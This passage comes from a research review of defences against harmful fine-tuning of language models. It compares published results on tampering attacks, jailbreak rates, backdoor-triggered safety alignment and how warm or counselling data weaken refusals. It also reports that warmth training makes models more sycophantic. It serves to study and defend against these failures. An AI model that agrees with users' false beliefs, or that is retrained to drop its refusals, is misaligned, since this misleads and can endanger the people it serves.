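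The researchers then rebuilt seven defences from their published descriptions, with the original settings, and applied each to three models. Booster, CRL and two others changed the average score after malicious tampering by no more than 0.04 on two of the models. CTRL, which rewrites the training data, and T-Vaccine, a variant of Vaccine, cut the two Llama models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro from around 40% to less than 10%, and the models still became harmful. Plain training on the same data as CTRL damaged the model in the same way, so CTRL's algorithm may not be the cause. The T-Vaccine paper measured usefulness only after fine-tuning on a task, so its tests could not have revealed the loss, which Rosati and colleagues' stability condition is meant to detect.

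Published settings may not suit a new model or a stronger attack, so Hossain and colleagues tuned two defences, Booster and a variant of TAR, separately for each model. They also added a weaker test, much closer to an accident, with a short training run and 2% harmful data. In this test, tuned Booster cut the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The tuned TAR variant cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full-strength attack, no setting of either defence brought the score below 0.82.

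The Booster result is the study's best evidence that a defence can work when the harmful share is small. It also shows the risk of relying on one model, since the same method, tuned with the same care, removed 0.49 on one model and 0.15 on the other. Undefended models also differ in ways that are hard to predict. In the Qwen 3 family, the versions trained further after the base stage generally ended up less harmful than the base models, while in the Llama 3 family they generally ended up more harmful.

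All these scores come from one judge, which agrees only moderately with other safety measures. Scores after malicious training are so high that there is little doubt about the main finding, but small differences, such as the one for CRL, could be due to the choice of judge.

### Seven kinds of ordinary data

TamperBench grew out of a smaller toolkit that Hossain and colleagues presented at a workshop in 2025. The earlier version is more useful for questions about ordinary data because it has seven training datasets, each available with several different proportions of harmful data.

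| Dataset | What the model learns to do | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 | Label phrases from film reviews | 5,000 |
| AG News | Sort news items by topic | 5,000 |
| GSM8K | Solve school maths problems | 5,000 |
| SAMSum | Summarise a conversation | 1,000 |
| SQL generation | Turn a question into a database query | 1,000 |
| Alpaca | Follow general instructions | 50,098 |
| Dolly | Follow general instructions | 14,624 |

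The group fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on these datasets, with 0%, 5% or 30% of the examples replaced by harmful ones from BeaverTails. They did this with no defence, with Vaccine, and with Lisa. For the main safety measure, a program counted an answer as unsafe if it contained no refusal phrase, such as "I cannot".

Lisa did well when much of the data was harmful. With Alpaca and 30% harmful data, a model defended with Lisa failed to refuse 18.6% of harmful prompts, compared with 38.5% both without a defence and with Vaccine. Vaccine slowed the rise in harm at the low share but lost most of its advantage at 30%.

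With no harmful examples in the training data, the order was reversed. The undefended model and the model with Vaccine each failed to refuse between 12% and 25% of harmful prompts, depending on the dataset, while the failure rate with Lisa went as high as 39%. Lisa therefore raised the failure rate by at least 14 percentage points on at least one dataset. A provider that adopted Lisa because of its results at 30% harmful data could have made its honest customers' models less safe.

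Searching for refusal phrases is a crude way to judge answers, although a language model that rated the same kinds of answers from 1 to 5 also gave Lisa's worst case a higher harm rating (3.04, against 2.64). The group used one value for the strength of Lisa's penalty throughout, and a different value might have worked better on harmless data. The model tested was also old by 2025. Even so, this comparison tests more directly than the larger studies whether a defence carries over to an ordinary customer's data, and the results suggest that Lisa may not.

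### Conversations as training data

SAMSum is the only one of the seven datasets made up of conversations, and it could easily pass for evidence about chatbots. The training objective shows why it isn't. Fine-tuning on SAMSum minimises

−log P(summary | conversation; θ + Δθ)

so the conversation is part of the input and the model learns to write a short, neutral report of it. For a support chatbot, the corresponding term is

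−log P(reply | conversation so far; θ + Δθ)

and the reply has to address a person who may be distressed. The second kind of training could teach a model to be warm, to agree, or to keep talking about a dangerous subject, and any of these might affect its refusals. Summarising teaches none of them. A defence that did well on SAMSum would have shown that it tolerates conversations in the input.

Alpaca and Dolly are somewhat closer to conversation, since their answers are often free text addressed to the user, but they consist mostly of single requests. MT-Bench has several turns, but the 2025 toolkit uses it only to test models after training. Scores stayed around 6.8 to 7.0 out of 10 for both the undefended model and the one defended with Lisa. This suggests that fine-tuning left general conversational ability intact, but the scores don't measure safety after training on conversations.

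The larger studies can't settle this, because most of their runs included no ordinary data. They are strong evidence that defences for released weights fail against a determined user, and that the seed, the software, the length of training and the base model can each change whether a defence appears to work. A provider that fixes the training recipe and has honest customers faces a milder problem. For that provider, the relevant results are the few from runs with a small or zero share of harmful data: CRL's modest gain, Booster's uneven gain and Lisa's apparent reversal. None of these results comes from a defended model trained on counselling data.

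## Experiments that change the ordinary training data

The ordinary training data, B, could affect how much safety an undefended model loses, which would change the undefended score S(∅; B, …). They could also affect how much of that loss a defence prevents, which would change the benefit E(B). Several studies since 2024 have varied B, but only some of them include a defence.

### Right answers and open-ended replies

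Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I Do (Safely)*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on seven datasets whose questions have a definite right answer, such as multiple-choice exams, true-or-false questions and GSM8K's maths problems. None of the seven datasets made the model more harmful when used in its usual format. The model complied with 0% of one set of harmful prompts both before and after training, and its compliance with a second set fell from 19%. They contrast this with the rates of 16.1% and 12.1% that Qi and colleagues had found for Alpaca and Dolly, and conclude that honest customers with this kind of data are unlikely to end up with a harmful model.

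The contrast is weaker than it looks, because Qi and colleagues used different prompts and a different judge, and because the prompts behind the 0% come from AdvBench, which is an easy test. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained the same model on GSM8K for longer. It complied with only 0.26% of AdvBench but 11.00% of DirectHarm4, a set of 400 requests that they wrote in four categories where fine-tuned models often fail to refuse.

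Eiras and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison, changing the form of the training data but keeping its content. GPT-3.5 complied with 0.19% of harmful prompts after training on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, in its usual format. After training on the same material rewritten as instructions and full replies, it complied with 29.42%. An honest customer building an assistant could easily want data in that form, though the researchers present the rewriting as something a malicious customer might do.

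Lyu and colleagues also compared three datasets using the same model, judge and harmful prompts. None of the training data were intentionally harmful.

| Training data | Harmful score on DirectHarm4, before and after |
|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths | 2.75% → 11.00% |
| OpenOrca, general instructions | 2.75% → 36.25% |
| ChatDoctor, medical questions and answers | 4.50% → 3.05% |

(ChatDoctor has its own system prompt, which probably explains the different starting score. The OpenOrca figure comes from a single run.)

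ChatDoctor is the closest of the three to counselling, and training on it did no measurable damage on this test. This is some evidence that training on long, advice-giving replies does not always weaken refusals. However, DirectHarm4 consists of blunt, one-sentence commands, unlike the messages patients write.

### Prompts that resemble the training data

Lyu and colleagues found that fine-tuning reduces safety most on inputs formatted like the training data. They varied the template, the fixed text that a developer puts around each user message. One template includes a safety prompt, which tells the model to be helpful but safe. When they trained on GSM8K and tested with this template, the harmful score on DirectHarm4 was 18.08%. When they trained without the safety prompt and added it only for testing, the harmful score was 1.08%, but maths accuracy was also lower, at 30.0% compared with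 33.5%. They recommend this second arrangement as a defence.

Content can have a similar effect. Lyu and colleagues wrote 100 prompts that begin like a GSM8K problem and end with a harmful request. The original model complied with 4 of them, and the model trained on GSM8K complied with 22. Mixing refusal examples into the training data cut the harmful score on DirectHarm4 from 11.00% to 0.25%, but the model still complied with 14 of the 100 maths-like prompts. Similarly, the ChatDoctor result may be a poor guide to how the model would respond to a harmful request in a patient's message.

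The customer's data can also resemble the safety data that the provider used for alignment. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, aligned two sizes of Llama 2 themselves to control this resemblance. For each customer task, they aligned the models on the 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples most similar to it, the same number of the least similar, or a random set. They measured similarity by comparing the model's internal state at the end of each example. In all eight comparisons on Alpaca and SAMSum, the models aligned with the most similar examples ended up 3 to 10.33 points more harmful than those aligned with the least similar ones.

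The 10.33-point gap comes from the larger model trained on SAMSum, which scored 80.33% with similar safety data and 70.00% with dissimilar data. Fine-tuning probably caused only part of it. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models aligned with 5,000 similar examples scored 16.67% on average, against 10.33% for those aligned with dissimilar ones. Results for the random sets did not always fall between the other two. The direction of the effect seems fairly reliable, but its size does not. If the effect holds for conversations, counselling data might be a hard case, because support conversations about self-harm presumably resemble some of the provider's safety examples much more than film reviews do. Hsiung and colleagues say their results may not extend to multi-turn dialogue, among other settings.

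### From datasets to single examples

The examples within a dataset differ greatly, though the 2024 experiments treated each dataset as a unit. He, Xia and Henderson (*What is in Your Safe Data?*, 2024) looked for the most damaging examples. Their method, as Hsiung and colleagues describe it, ranks harmless examples by how closely the model's internal representations of them match those of 100 harmful examples. The 100 top-ranked Alpaca examples were mostly requests for lists. When Hsiung and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a selection made this way, its harmful score rose from 0% to 40.67%. The score was 56.33% when they instead used 100 list requests found by grouping similar examples, without comparing them to harmful ones. They suggest that a narrow, uniform dataset does more damage because the model fits it too closely. A company's support transcripts could well be this uniform.

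Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, give every example a risk score. They fine-tune one copy of the model on harmful data and another on preferences for safe answers, and treat the resulting changes in the weights as a danger direction and a safety direction. For a harmless example z, they then compute

risk(z) = Σ [⟨u, d⟩ − ⟨u, s⟩]

where u is the change that one training step on z would make to a weight matrix, d and s are the danger and safety directions for that matrix, and the sum runs over all the matrices that LoRA adapts. They scale u, d and s to length one, so the score depends only on where the update points.

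To test the risk scores, they ranked Dolly examples by risk and trained Qwen3-8B separately on five groups of 1,000. The harmful scores were 71.27%, 29.45%, 10.18%, 7.27% and 2.55%, from the highest-risk group to the lowest. Risk scores computed with a Llama model also put the groups in the right order for Qwen, so the risk seems to be partly a property of the data. The two versions of the 2024 method ordered the groups correctly in only one of twelve tests.

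A result for "Dolly" is therefore an average over very different examples, as a result for "counselling data" would be. Someone reading the examples may be able to spot some of the risk. An existing reward model, which rated how safe each example looked, separated the top and bottom groups by 43.8 points on average, compared with 49.9 for the new scores, although it usually put the middle groups in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues trained for ten passes at a learning rate chosen to cause clear damage, so a milder run would probably show smaller differences.

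Other researchers have looked for measurable features that make a whole dataset risky. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 on six datasets and then attacked each model with three kinds of adversarial prompt. Attacks succeeded more often when the training data had longer answers, more toxic text and more negative sentiment in the prompts. Counselling data have long answers and plenty of negative sentiment, so training on them may also make a model easier to attack.

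But the study is weak evidence about which harmless datasets are risky, because two of its six datasets were openly harmful and account for nearly all the variation. The average success rate was 18.8% for the original model, between 20.0% and 21.7% after training on the other four datasets, and 42.5% and 61.7% after training on the two harmful ones. The reported p-values are about what 18 observations would give, which suggests that the analysis counted each dataset three times, once per attack. With six observations, the correlation for answer length (0.71) would not be statistically significant.

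### One defence on two kinds of data

In a comparison that bears directly on E(B), Hsiung and colleagues also fine-tuned one aligned model on Alpaca and on SAMSum, and tried two defences with each dataset. SafeInstr mixes safety examples into the customer's data. Backdoor Enhanced Alignment (BEA) does the same, but puts a secret phrase in front of the safety examples. The provider later adds this phrase to users' prompts to trigger safe behaviour.

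| Harmful score after fine-tuning | Alpaca | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 32.33% | 29.67% |
| SafeInstr | 21.67% | 2.67% |
| BEA | 3.67% | 2.00% |

SafeInstr reduced harm by 27.0 points on SAMSum but only 10.7 on Alpaca, although the undefended scores are close. Testing only on SAMSum would have made the two defences look about equally good. Alpaca is roughly three times as large, so the longer training run may explain part of the difference. Safety examples made up 3% of the data in both SafeInstr runs, so the Alpaca run had more of them.

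The format of the safety examples also matters. Eiras and colleagues compared ordinary safety examples with ones that a language model had rephrased to match the format and style of the customer's data. In one test, they trained Llama 2 on a mix of three altered formats of PIQA. The harmful score on AdvBench was 7.50% with no defence, 27.88% with ordinary safety examples and 0.00% with the rephrased ones. The ordinary examples were therefore worse than no defence on AdvBench, although they made no difference on the second set of prompts. Mixing in the rephrased examples tended to make the model refuse more harmless requests than the other mixtures did.

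Hsiung and colleagues found that alignment is less durable when the safety data resemble the fine-tuning data. But they varied the safety data used before fine-tuning, which later training can overwrite. The rephrased examples are part of the fine-tuning itself, which is probably why their similarity helps. If so, a provider that fine-tunes models on support conversations should mix in safety examples that look like support conversations.

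### Giving less weight to suspicious examples

Some defences try to recognise harmful examples during training and learn less from them. How well they do this could depend heavily on what the ordinary examples look like.

*Antibody*, as described earlier, gives each example a score r, which is high if the current model finds the training answer more probable than a refusal. It draws the refusal at random from 100 stock phrases. It then turns the scores in each batch, normally 16 examples, into weights:

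wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/τ)

The weights in each batch add up to 1, so an example can gain weight only if others in the batch lose it. The constant τ controls how sharply the weights differ. At τ = 1, the value in the paper's experiments, an example that scores 3 points higher than another gets about 20 times its weight. As the model learns the customer's task, the ordinary answers become more probable and their weights should rise further.

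The weighting is only one part of the defence. On GSM8K, the harmful score was 23.94% without any defence and 13.02% with the first change to the alignment stage. Adding the weights lowered it to 4.44%. A second change to the alignment stage, which keeps refusals likely after a simulated step of harmful training, lowered it to 1.24%.

The Bayesian Data Scheduler, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, propose, uses the training loss instead. It trains the model on the provider's refusal examples and the customer's data at the same time, and keeps an adjustable number wᵢ for each customer example. A softmax, the same kind of formula as above, converts these numbers into weights σᵢ across the whole dataset. Leaving out constants, random noise and a term for prior beliefs, each step changes wᵢ by

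−σᵢ (ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)

where ℓᵢ is the model's current loss on the example and ℓ̄ is the weighted average loss. An example that the model fits better than average gains weight, and one that it fits worse loses weight. Harmful examples conflict with the refusals that the model is learning at the same time, so their loss should stay high. (The method is Bayesian because it treats the weights as unknown quantities and samples them from a probability distribution, given both datasets.)

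Hu and colleagues tested harmful shares up to 100%, where the harmful score was still only 1.80%. With no ordinary examples left for the weighting to favour, continued training on refusals probably accounts for much of that low score. A low harmful score therefore doesn't show that the weights have separated the examples correctly.

### Why counselling data might be harder to sort

One hypothesis is that harmful examples are harder to tell from ordinary ones in counselling data than in the standard tasks, and that defences that rely on weighting therefore work less well there.

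This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the reasoning. Suppose we average log-probabilities over the tokens in each answer, which removes the effect of length discussed earlier.

| Training example | Its answer | A refusal | r | Weight relative to the harmful example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review, one-word label | −0.1 | −2.0 | 1.9 | 15 |
| Support reply about exam stress | −1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | 6 |
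| Support reply about self-harm | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.3 |
| Harmful answer | −1.0 | −0.2 | −0.8 | 1 |

Two things narrow the gap in weight between good replies and harmful answers. A sympathetic reply can be worded in many ways, so the model gives any particular wording a lower probability than it gives a one-word label. And if a message mentions self-harm or abuse, an aligned model may be inclined to refuse or recite a stock phrase instead. In the third row, a good reply to a person in danger gets hardly more weight than a harmful answer.

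The same could happen with the loss-based weights. The model can soon predict film-review labels almost perfectly. Its loss on varied personal replies should fall more slowly and stay closer to its loss on harmful answers. Replies about self-harm may also conflict with the refusal examples it is trained on alongside them.

If the hypothesis is right, a defence could let harmful examples through, which would raise the harmful score. It could also suppress the support replies that most resemble harmful ones, so that the chatbot learns least from conversations about a crisis. An average measure of reply quality could easily miss the second problem, because such conversations may be a small part of the data.

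The hypothesis could be wrong for two reasons. First, harmful examples from BeaverTails are single questions with single answers, so their style alone might make them stand out among long conversations. The hypothesis is more plausible for harmful replies that are part of the counselling data, such as one that encourages a person to stop eating. Second, after 20 passes over 1,000 examples, a model may have memorised even varied replies, which would lower their loss.

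### What the published scores show

Both papers report results on SST2, AG News, GSM8K and AlpacaEval with Llama 2 7B. If open-ended replies make sorting harder, the weighting defences should do worse on AlpacaEval than on the other three.

| Harmful score (%) | SST2 | AG News | GSM8K | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***Antibody*'s tests, 20% harmful** | | | | |
| No defence | 36.29 | 34.57 | 23.94 | 39.48 |
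| Booster | 14.31 | 15.88 | 9.06 | 36.91 |
| Lisa | 22.94 | 20.93 | 5.86 | 11.44 |
| Antibody | 1.48 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 24.18 |
| **Hu and colleagues' tests, 10% harmful** | | | | |
| No defence | 33.70 | 30.70 | 14.80 | 40.70 |
| Booster | 8.30 | 7.10 | 6.40 | 36.70 |
| Lisa | 23.70 | 16.80 | 5.10 | 14.30 |
| Bayesian Data Scheduler | 1.20 | 1.10 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

*Antibody*'s score jumps on AlpacaEval, as the hypothesis predicts, but the score of the other weighting defence, the scheduler, barely changes. The scheduler scores 2.30%, which is 1.1 points above its score on SST2. That gap is about the 95% margin of error for a difference between two sets of 1,000 answers.

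The extra passes over the data in *Antibody*'s AlpacaEval run don't seem to explain the jump on their own, because the harmful score was still below 10% after just as many passes on GSM8K. But a single run on AlpacaEval is weak evidence.

It is also unclear whether the weighting is what failed. *Antibody*'s alignment stage is closely related to Booster, which did little on AlpacaEval in both papers. Its benefit there was 2.6 points in one and 4.0 in the other, compared with 22.0 and 25.4 on SST2. If we use Booster as a rough stand-in for the alignment stage alone, the rest of *Antibody* removed about 90% of the remaining harm on SST2 and about 34% on AlpacaEval. The weighting may have become less effective, or it may have started from a model whose refusals were already weakening. *Antibody* does not report the effect of each component on AlpacaEval, which would help to decide between these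 explanations.

Lisa shows the opposite pattern to Booster, with a benefit more than twice as large on AlpacaEval as on SST2 in both papers. Unlike Booster and *Antibody*, Lisa and the scheduler keep training the model on refusals while it learns the customer's task. That difference fits the AlpacaEval column better than whether a defence weights examples. I arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, and it is based on only four defences and one dataset, but it would also account for the scheduler's low score when all the data were harmful.

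Two further results count against the simple version of the hypothesis, that short labels always make sorting easy. On Gemma 2, *Antibody* did worst on film reviews, with a harmful score of 11.30%, against 1.91% on AG News and 0.91% on GSM8K. Hu and colleagues used SST2 to train a small network that assigns weights, and when they applied it to AG News without retraining, the harmful score was 2.80%. The network had evidently learned something about harmful examples that did not depend on film reviews, though both tasks have very short answers.

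Whatever the explanation, the table is good evidence that how much a defence helps depends on the ordinary data. The undefended scores for SST2 and AlpacaEval differ by 3 points in one paper and 7 in the other, while Booster's benefit differs by about 20 points in both. If a provider chose Booster for its results on labelling tasks, it could do almost nothing when customers train on open-ended answers.

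AlpacaEval can substitute for counselling data in some respects. Its varied free-text answers test whether a defence still works when the model can't predict replies word for word. The film review and the reply about exam stress in the invented example differ in this way. But AlpacaEval's questions are single requests, and few if any come from people in distress or mention something an aligned model might refuse to discuss.

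The scheduler's result is therefore a reason to doubt that long, varied replies are enough to make weighting fail, but it does not test the row about self-harm. Both papers plot the scores or weights that their methods give to harmful and ordinary examples. The same kind of plot for support conversations, with those that mention self-harm or abuse shown separately, would test the hypothesis directly.

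## Experiments with warm, empathetic and counselling dialogue

A developer who fine-tunes a support chatbot usually wants it to reply warmly and respond well to upset users. Several research groups have studied how such training affects an undefended model. Their results give the undefended score S(∅; B, …) for this kind of data, which is one of the two scores we need to calculate a defence's benefit.

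### The available datasets

The most popular dataset may not be the most suitable. *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), a review of dialogue systems for emotional support, found that many of them used EmpatheticDialogues, a set of 25,000 conversations in which one speaker responds to the other's feelings. In one group of ten studies, only one used ESConv, which is closer to counselling.

ESConv is a dataset of conversations between pairs of crowdworkers, one seeking help and the other giving support. The supporters use eight strategies in three stages: exploring the problem, comforting the person and suggesting action. *An Offline Mobile Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (2025) likens their support to that of friends or family in a non-clinical setting. The dataset has 1,300 conversations, with a mean of 29.5 turns per conversation and 16.4 words per turn, according to *Context-Emotion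 Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation* (2025).

These lengths affect what a harmful share of 10% means. Suppose a training set has 900 ESConv examples and 100 harmful examples with 50-token answers, at about 1.3 tokens per word. The harmful answers supply about 21% of the answer tokens if each ESConv example contains one reply by the supporter, but less than 2% if each example is a whole conversation and the model learns all of the supporter's turns. A study that uses ESConv therefore needs to report how it divided the conversations.

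ESConv also leaves out the hardest cases. *Facilitating Multi-turn Emotional Support Conversation with Positive Emotion Elicitation* (2023) trains a system on it but makes no claim that the system would help in conversations about self-harm or suicide. The paper describes the data as everyday support, free of sensitive personal information and unethical language. A defence might perform well on ESConv and still suppress good replies to someone in danger.

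Other datasets are larger or closer to clinical work. *The Future of Cognitive Strategy-enhanced Persuasive Dialogue Agents* (2024) lists AugESC, which used language models to expand ESConv to 65,000 conversations, and PsyQA, which has 22,000 questions and 56,000 long answers from a Chinese mental health platform. *MentalChat16K* (Xu, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2025) released a dataset for mental health assistance that later studies have used for both training and testing.

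### Making a model's replies warmer

The most careful study of warmth is *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). The researchers deliberately avoided counselling data and used ShareGPT, a public collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. They sampled 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 replies, equally from six types of query. One type was requests that ChatGPT had refused, which they included to avoid accidentally training the models to stop refusing. GPT-4o then rewrote each reply to sound warmer while keeping its meaning, and the researchers checked 50 of the results.

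They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (with 8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B and GPT-4o on these data. Warmth rose quickly during the first two passes over the data and then levelled off, so they tested each model after two passes. The tests covered general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

The warm models gave wrong answers more often on all four tests. The increase was 8.6 percentage points for medicine, 8.4 for common falsehoods, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for general knowledge. After adjusting for differences between tasks and models, the average was 7.43 points. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably includes the harder conditions described next.)

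The researchers then added a sentence about the user's feelings, relationship with the model or reasons for asking. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models grew from 7.43 to 11.9 points. When the user expressed admiration for the model, it shrank to 5.24. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. The warm models were also more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with a user's mistaken belief. When users stated a wrong answer, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

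Something other than warmth could have caused these errors, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks:

- Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.
- They trained three of the models on the same conversations with "cold" replies, which were direct, concise and neutral. The error rates of these models ranged from 3 points higher than the originals to 13 points lower.
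- Asking three of the original models to be warm, without any training, produced a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.
- Scores on broad knowledge and school maths hardly changed, except that the smaller Llama model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

They also tested refusals with AdvBench. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the original models, with no model's rate changing by more than about two percentage points. A developer who checked only general ability and refusals would have missed the damage.

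### A dispute about the cause

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue that the study lacked a control trained on the same conversations with the original replies. Cold rewriting also changes the style, and concise, direct replies might improve accuracy. They therefore rebuilt the dataset at about ten times the size and trained three models on the original replies, on warm replies, and on "adaptive" replies whose tone depended on the subject.

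Training on the original replies did about as much damage as training on the warm ones, and sometimes more. Llama 3.1's score on the test of common falsehoods fell by 9 points with either version. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is the mismatch between long conversations and short factual tests. This is good evidence that training can reduce accuracy without warm replies, but it doesn't fully explain why the cold models did so well in the earlier study. Training on ten times as much data may have caused forgetting that the smaller dataset did not.

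Unlike the earlier study, this one measured safety by having GPT-4o judge answers to 700 BeaverTails prompts. The table shows harmful scores converted from the reported rates of safe answers.

| Harmful score after training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19% | 7% | 10% |
| Original replies | 16% | 13% | 11% |
| Warm replies | 21% | 11% | 14% |
| Adaptive replies | 13% | 13% | 8% |

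Compared with the original replies, warm replies made two models more harmful and one less harmful. The largest difference, 5 points on Llama, is only slightly larger than the margin of error from the choice of prompts. Warmth alone therefore seems to have little effect on refusals, at least for this kind of data.

Shi and colleagues also added emotional sentences to test prompts. Cheerful sentences gave the lowest or joint-lowest rate of safe answers in all six models they tested this way. Angry and desperate sentences made the DeepSeek models safer by 4.0 to 7.5 points. Tests for a support chatbot should therefore include harmful requests in several moods, since a test with only distressed users could make the chatbot look safer than it is.

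A second training set in the same study did contain counselling data. Of its 4,803 examples, 16.7% were emotional support and another 29.1% were medical and safety material. No model was trained on the support examples alone, so their effect can't be separated from that of the other data.

### Training directly on support conversations

*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about counselling data. In the first experiment, Cheung and Yang fine-tuned four models on 1,431 examples from each of four sources. Two were EmpatheticDialogues and ESConv, used without rewriting. The third, "Lahnala-style", contained empathetic conversations prepared with a method from 2022. The fourth came from PersonaFuse, a collection of conversations sorted by personality, and included only users low in agreeableness, who tend to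 be sceptical, direct and hard to pressure. None of the sources had safety labels.

They gave each model 300 harmful instructions in ten categories and counted the answers that contained none of about 30 refusal phrases. They call the percentage of such answers the jailbreak success rate, although the instructions are plain requests with no jailbreaking tricks.

| Jailbreak success (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
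|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.00 | 59.67 | 36.67 | 94.33 |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 75.00 | 88.33 | 59.00 | 89.67 |
| ESConv | 55.33 | 44.33 | 41.00 | 84.67 |
| Lahnala-style | 78.00 | 83.67 | 79.33 | 88.67 |
| PersonaFuse, low agreeableness | 36.00 | 43.33 | 34.33 | 51.33 |

EmpatheticDialogues made three of the models much worse. ESConv made Qwen worse by 15 points and Mistral better by the same amount. The margin of error for one such difference is about 8 points, so chance in the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain either of these changes, but it could explain the 4-point rise on SmolLM3.

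On Mistral, the two best-known support datasets, EmpatheticDialogues and ESConv, gave results 44 points apart. Counselling datasets therefore can't be treated as interchangeable, and a test on EmpatheticDialogues could be a very poor guide to the effects of ESConv. The difference could come from conversation length, the supporters' strategies or something else, but the experiment wasn't designed to identify the cause.

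The Llama model complied with 94% of the harmful requests before any training, so it had almost no safety behaviour to lose. PersonaFuse cut that rate to 51.33%, which is a real improvement, but adding refusals to such a model is weak evidence about preserving safety that a provider has already built in.

Cheung and Yang also ran a second test of 265 prompts, 165 of which disguise the request or try to persuade the model. On this test, training on ESConv no longer made Mistral safer; its score was 78.11% before training and 78.49% after. The scores rose from 78.49% to 81.13% on Qwen and from 67.17% to 76.60% on SmolLM3, and fell from 96.98% to 90.57% on Llama. Only Llama was safer on both tests after training on ESConv.

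Both tests rely on refusal phrases, so they could misclassify "I'm sorry you're going through this" as a refusal. They could also count a short, sympathetic and harmless reply as a successful attack. The rates are therefore better evidence of a change in the models' behaviour than of how dangerous their answers became.

### Changing the users in the data

Cheung and Yang's proposed remedy is based on the idea that support data weaken refusals because the supporter in most of these conversations is warm and also goes along with what the other person says, so a model may learn the two together. If the users in the data are difficult, the model is trained on replies that stay warm without giving in.

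Cheung and Yang chose low agreeableness after a pilot in which they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ten subsets of PersonaFuse, one for users high and one for users low in each of five personality traits. Low agreeableness gave the lowest jailbreak rate. The main experiments reused the same model and benchmark. Picking the lowest of ten rates favours one that was low partly by chance, so the other three models are the fairer test, as Cheung and Yang acknowledge.

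Their second experiment applied the idea to ShareGPT, with about 3,000 examples per condition. GPT-4o rewrote the replies to be warm, the users' messages to be disagreeable, or both. When it rewrote both, it also made the replies calm enough to defuse the tension. Each cell below gives the rate on the 300 plain requests, then on the 265 mixed prompts.

| Experiment 2 (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
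|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.33 / 78.49 | 60.67 / 78.11 | 38.00 / 67.17 | 95.67 / 87.92 |
| Warm replies only | 49.00 / 32.08 | 36.00 / 78.11 | 51.67 / 76.60 | 56.33 / 82.26 |
| Disagreeable users only | 35.67 / 30.57 | 32.33 / 76.98 | 18.00 / 63.77 | 22.33 / 71.32 |
| Both (the full remedy) | 41.33 / 37.74 | 26.67 / 72.45 | 42.33 / 62.26 | 27.67 / 71.70 |

The full remedy did better than warm replies alone in seven of the eight comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in three after a correction for testing four models. The exception was Qwen, which did worse on the mixed prompts. Compared with no training, the remedy also made Qwen and SmolLM3 slightly worse on the plain requests. Cheung and Yang's own figures therefore don't support their statement that the remedy improved both rates on all four models.

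In the third row, changing only the users gave a lower rate on the plain requests than the full remedy did for every model except Mistral, with a gap of 24 points on SmolLM3. Warm replies therefore seem to raise the rate somewhat even when the users are disagreeable. Cheung and Yang prefer the full remedy because the training was meant to make the replies warmer, and changing only the users did not reliably do that.

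The comparison is also confounded, because the instructions for the full remedy told GPT-4o to refuse harmful requests when necessary and to avoid agreeing with unsafe ideas, while the instructions for warm replies didn't mention safety. Some of the remedy's benefit may therefore come from ordinary safety guidance. This guidance can't explain all of the benefit, because changing only the users and leaving the replies as they were also lowered the rates.

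As an explanation, Cheung and Yang propose that a model has one internal direction for warmth and another for complying with harmful requests. If the two are close, pushing the model towards warmth also pushes it towards compliance. They measured this closeness as |cos θ|, where θ is the angle between the two directions. The full remedy gave a slightly lower value than warm replies on three of the four models, but warm training by itself also lowered the value on every model. On Qwen, warm training lowered it from 0.074 to 0.037 while the jailbreak rate rose from 40.33% to 49.00%, the opposite of what the explanation would suggest. Cheung and Yang call this evidence exploratory.

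### The same remedy on mental health data

The third experiment used MentalChat16K. Cheung and Yang made two training sets of 1,000 examples each, one with warm replies and one with the full remedy.

| Experiment 3 (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.00 / 78.49 | 59.33 / 78.11 | 39.33 / 67.17 | 95.33 / 87.92 |
| Warm replies only | 74.00 / 86.42 | 61.00 / 87.17 | 25.00 / 61.89 | 60.67 / 83.40 |
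| Full remedy | 66.00 / 64.91 | 52.67 / 77.74 | 8.00 / 32.45 | 34.00 / 76.23 |

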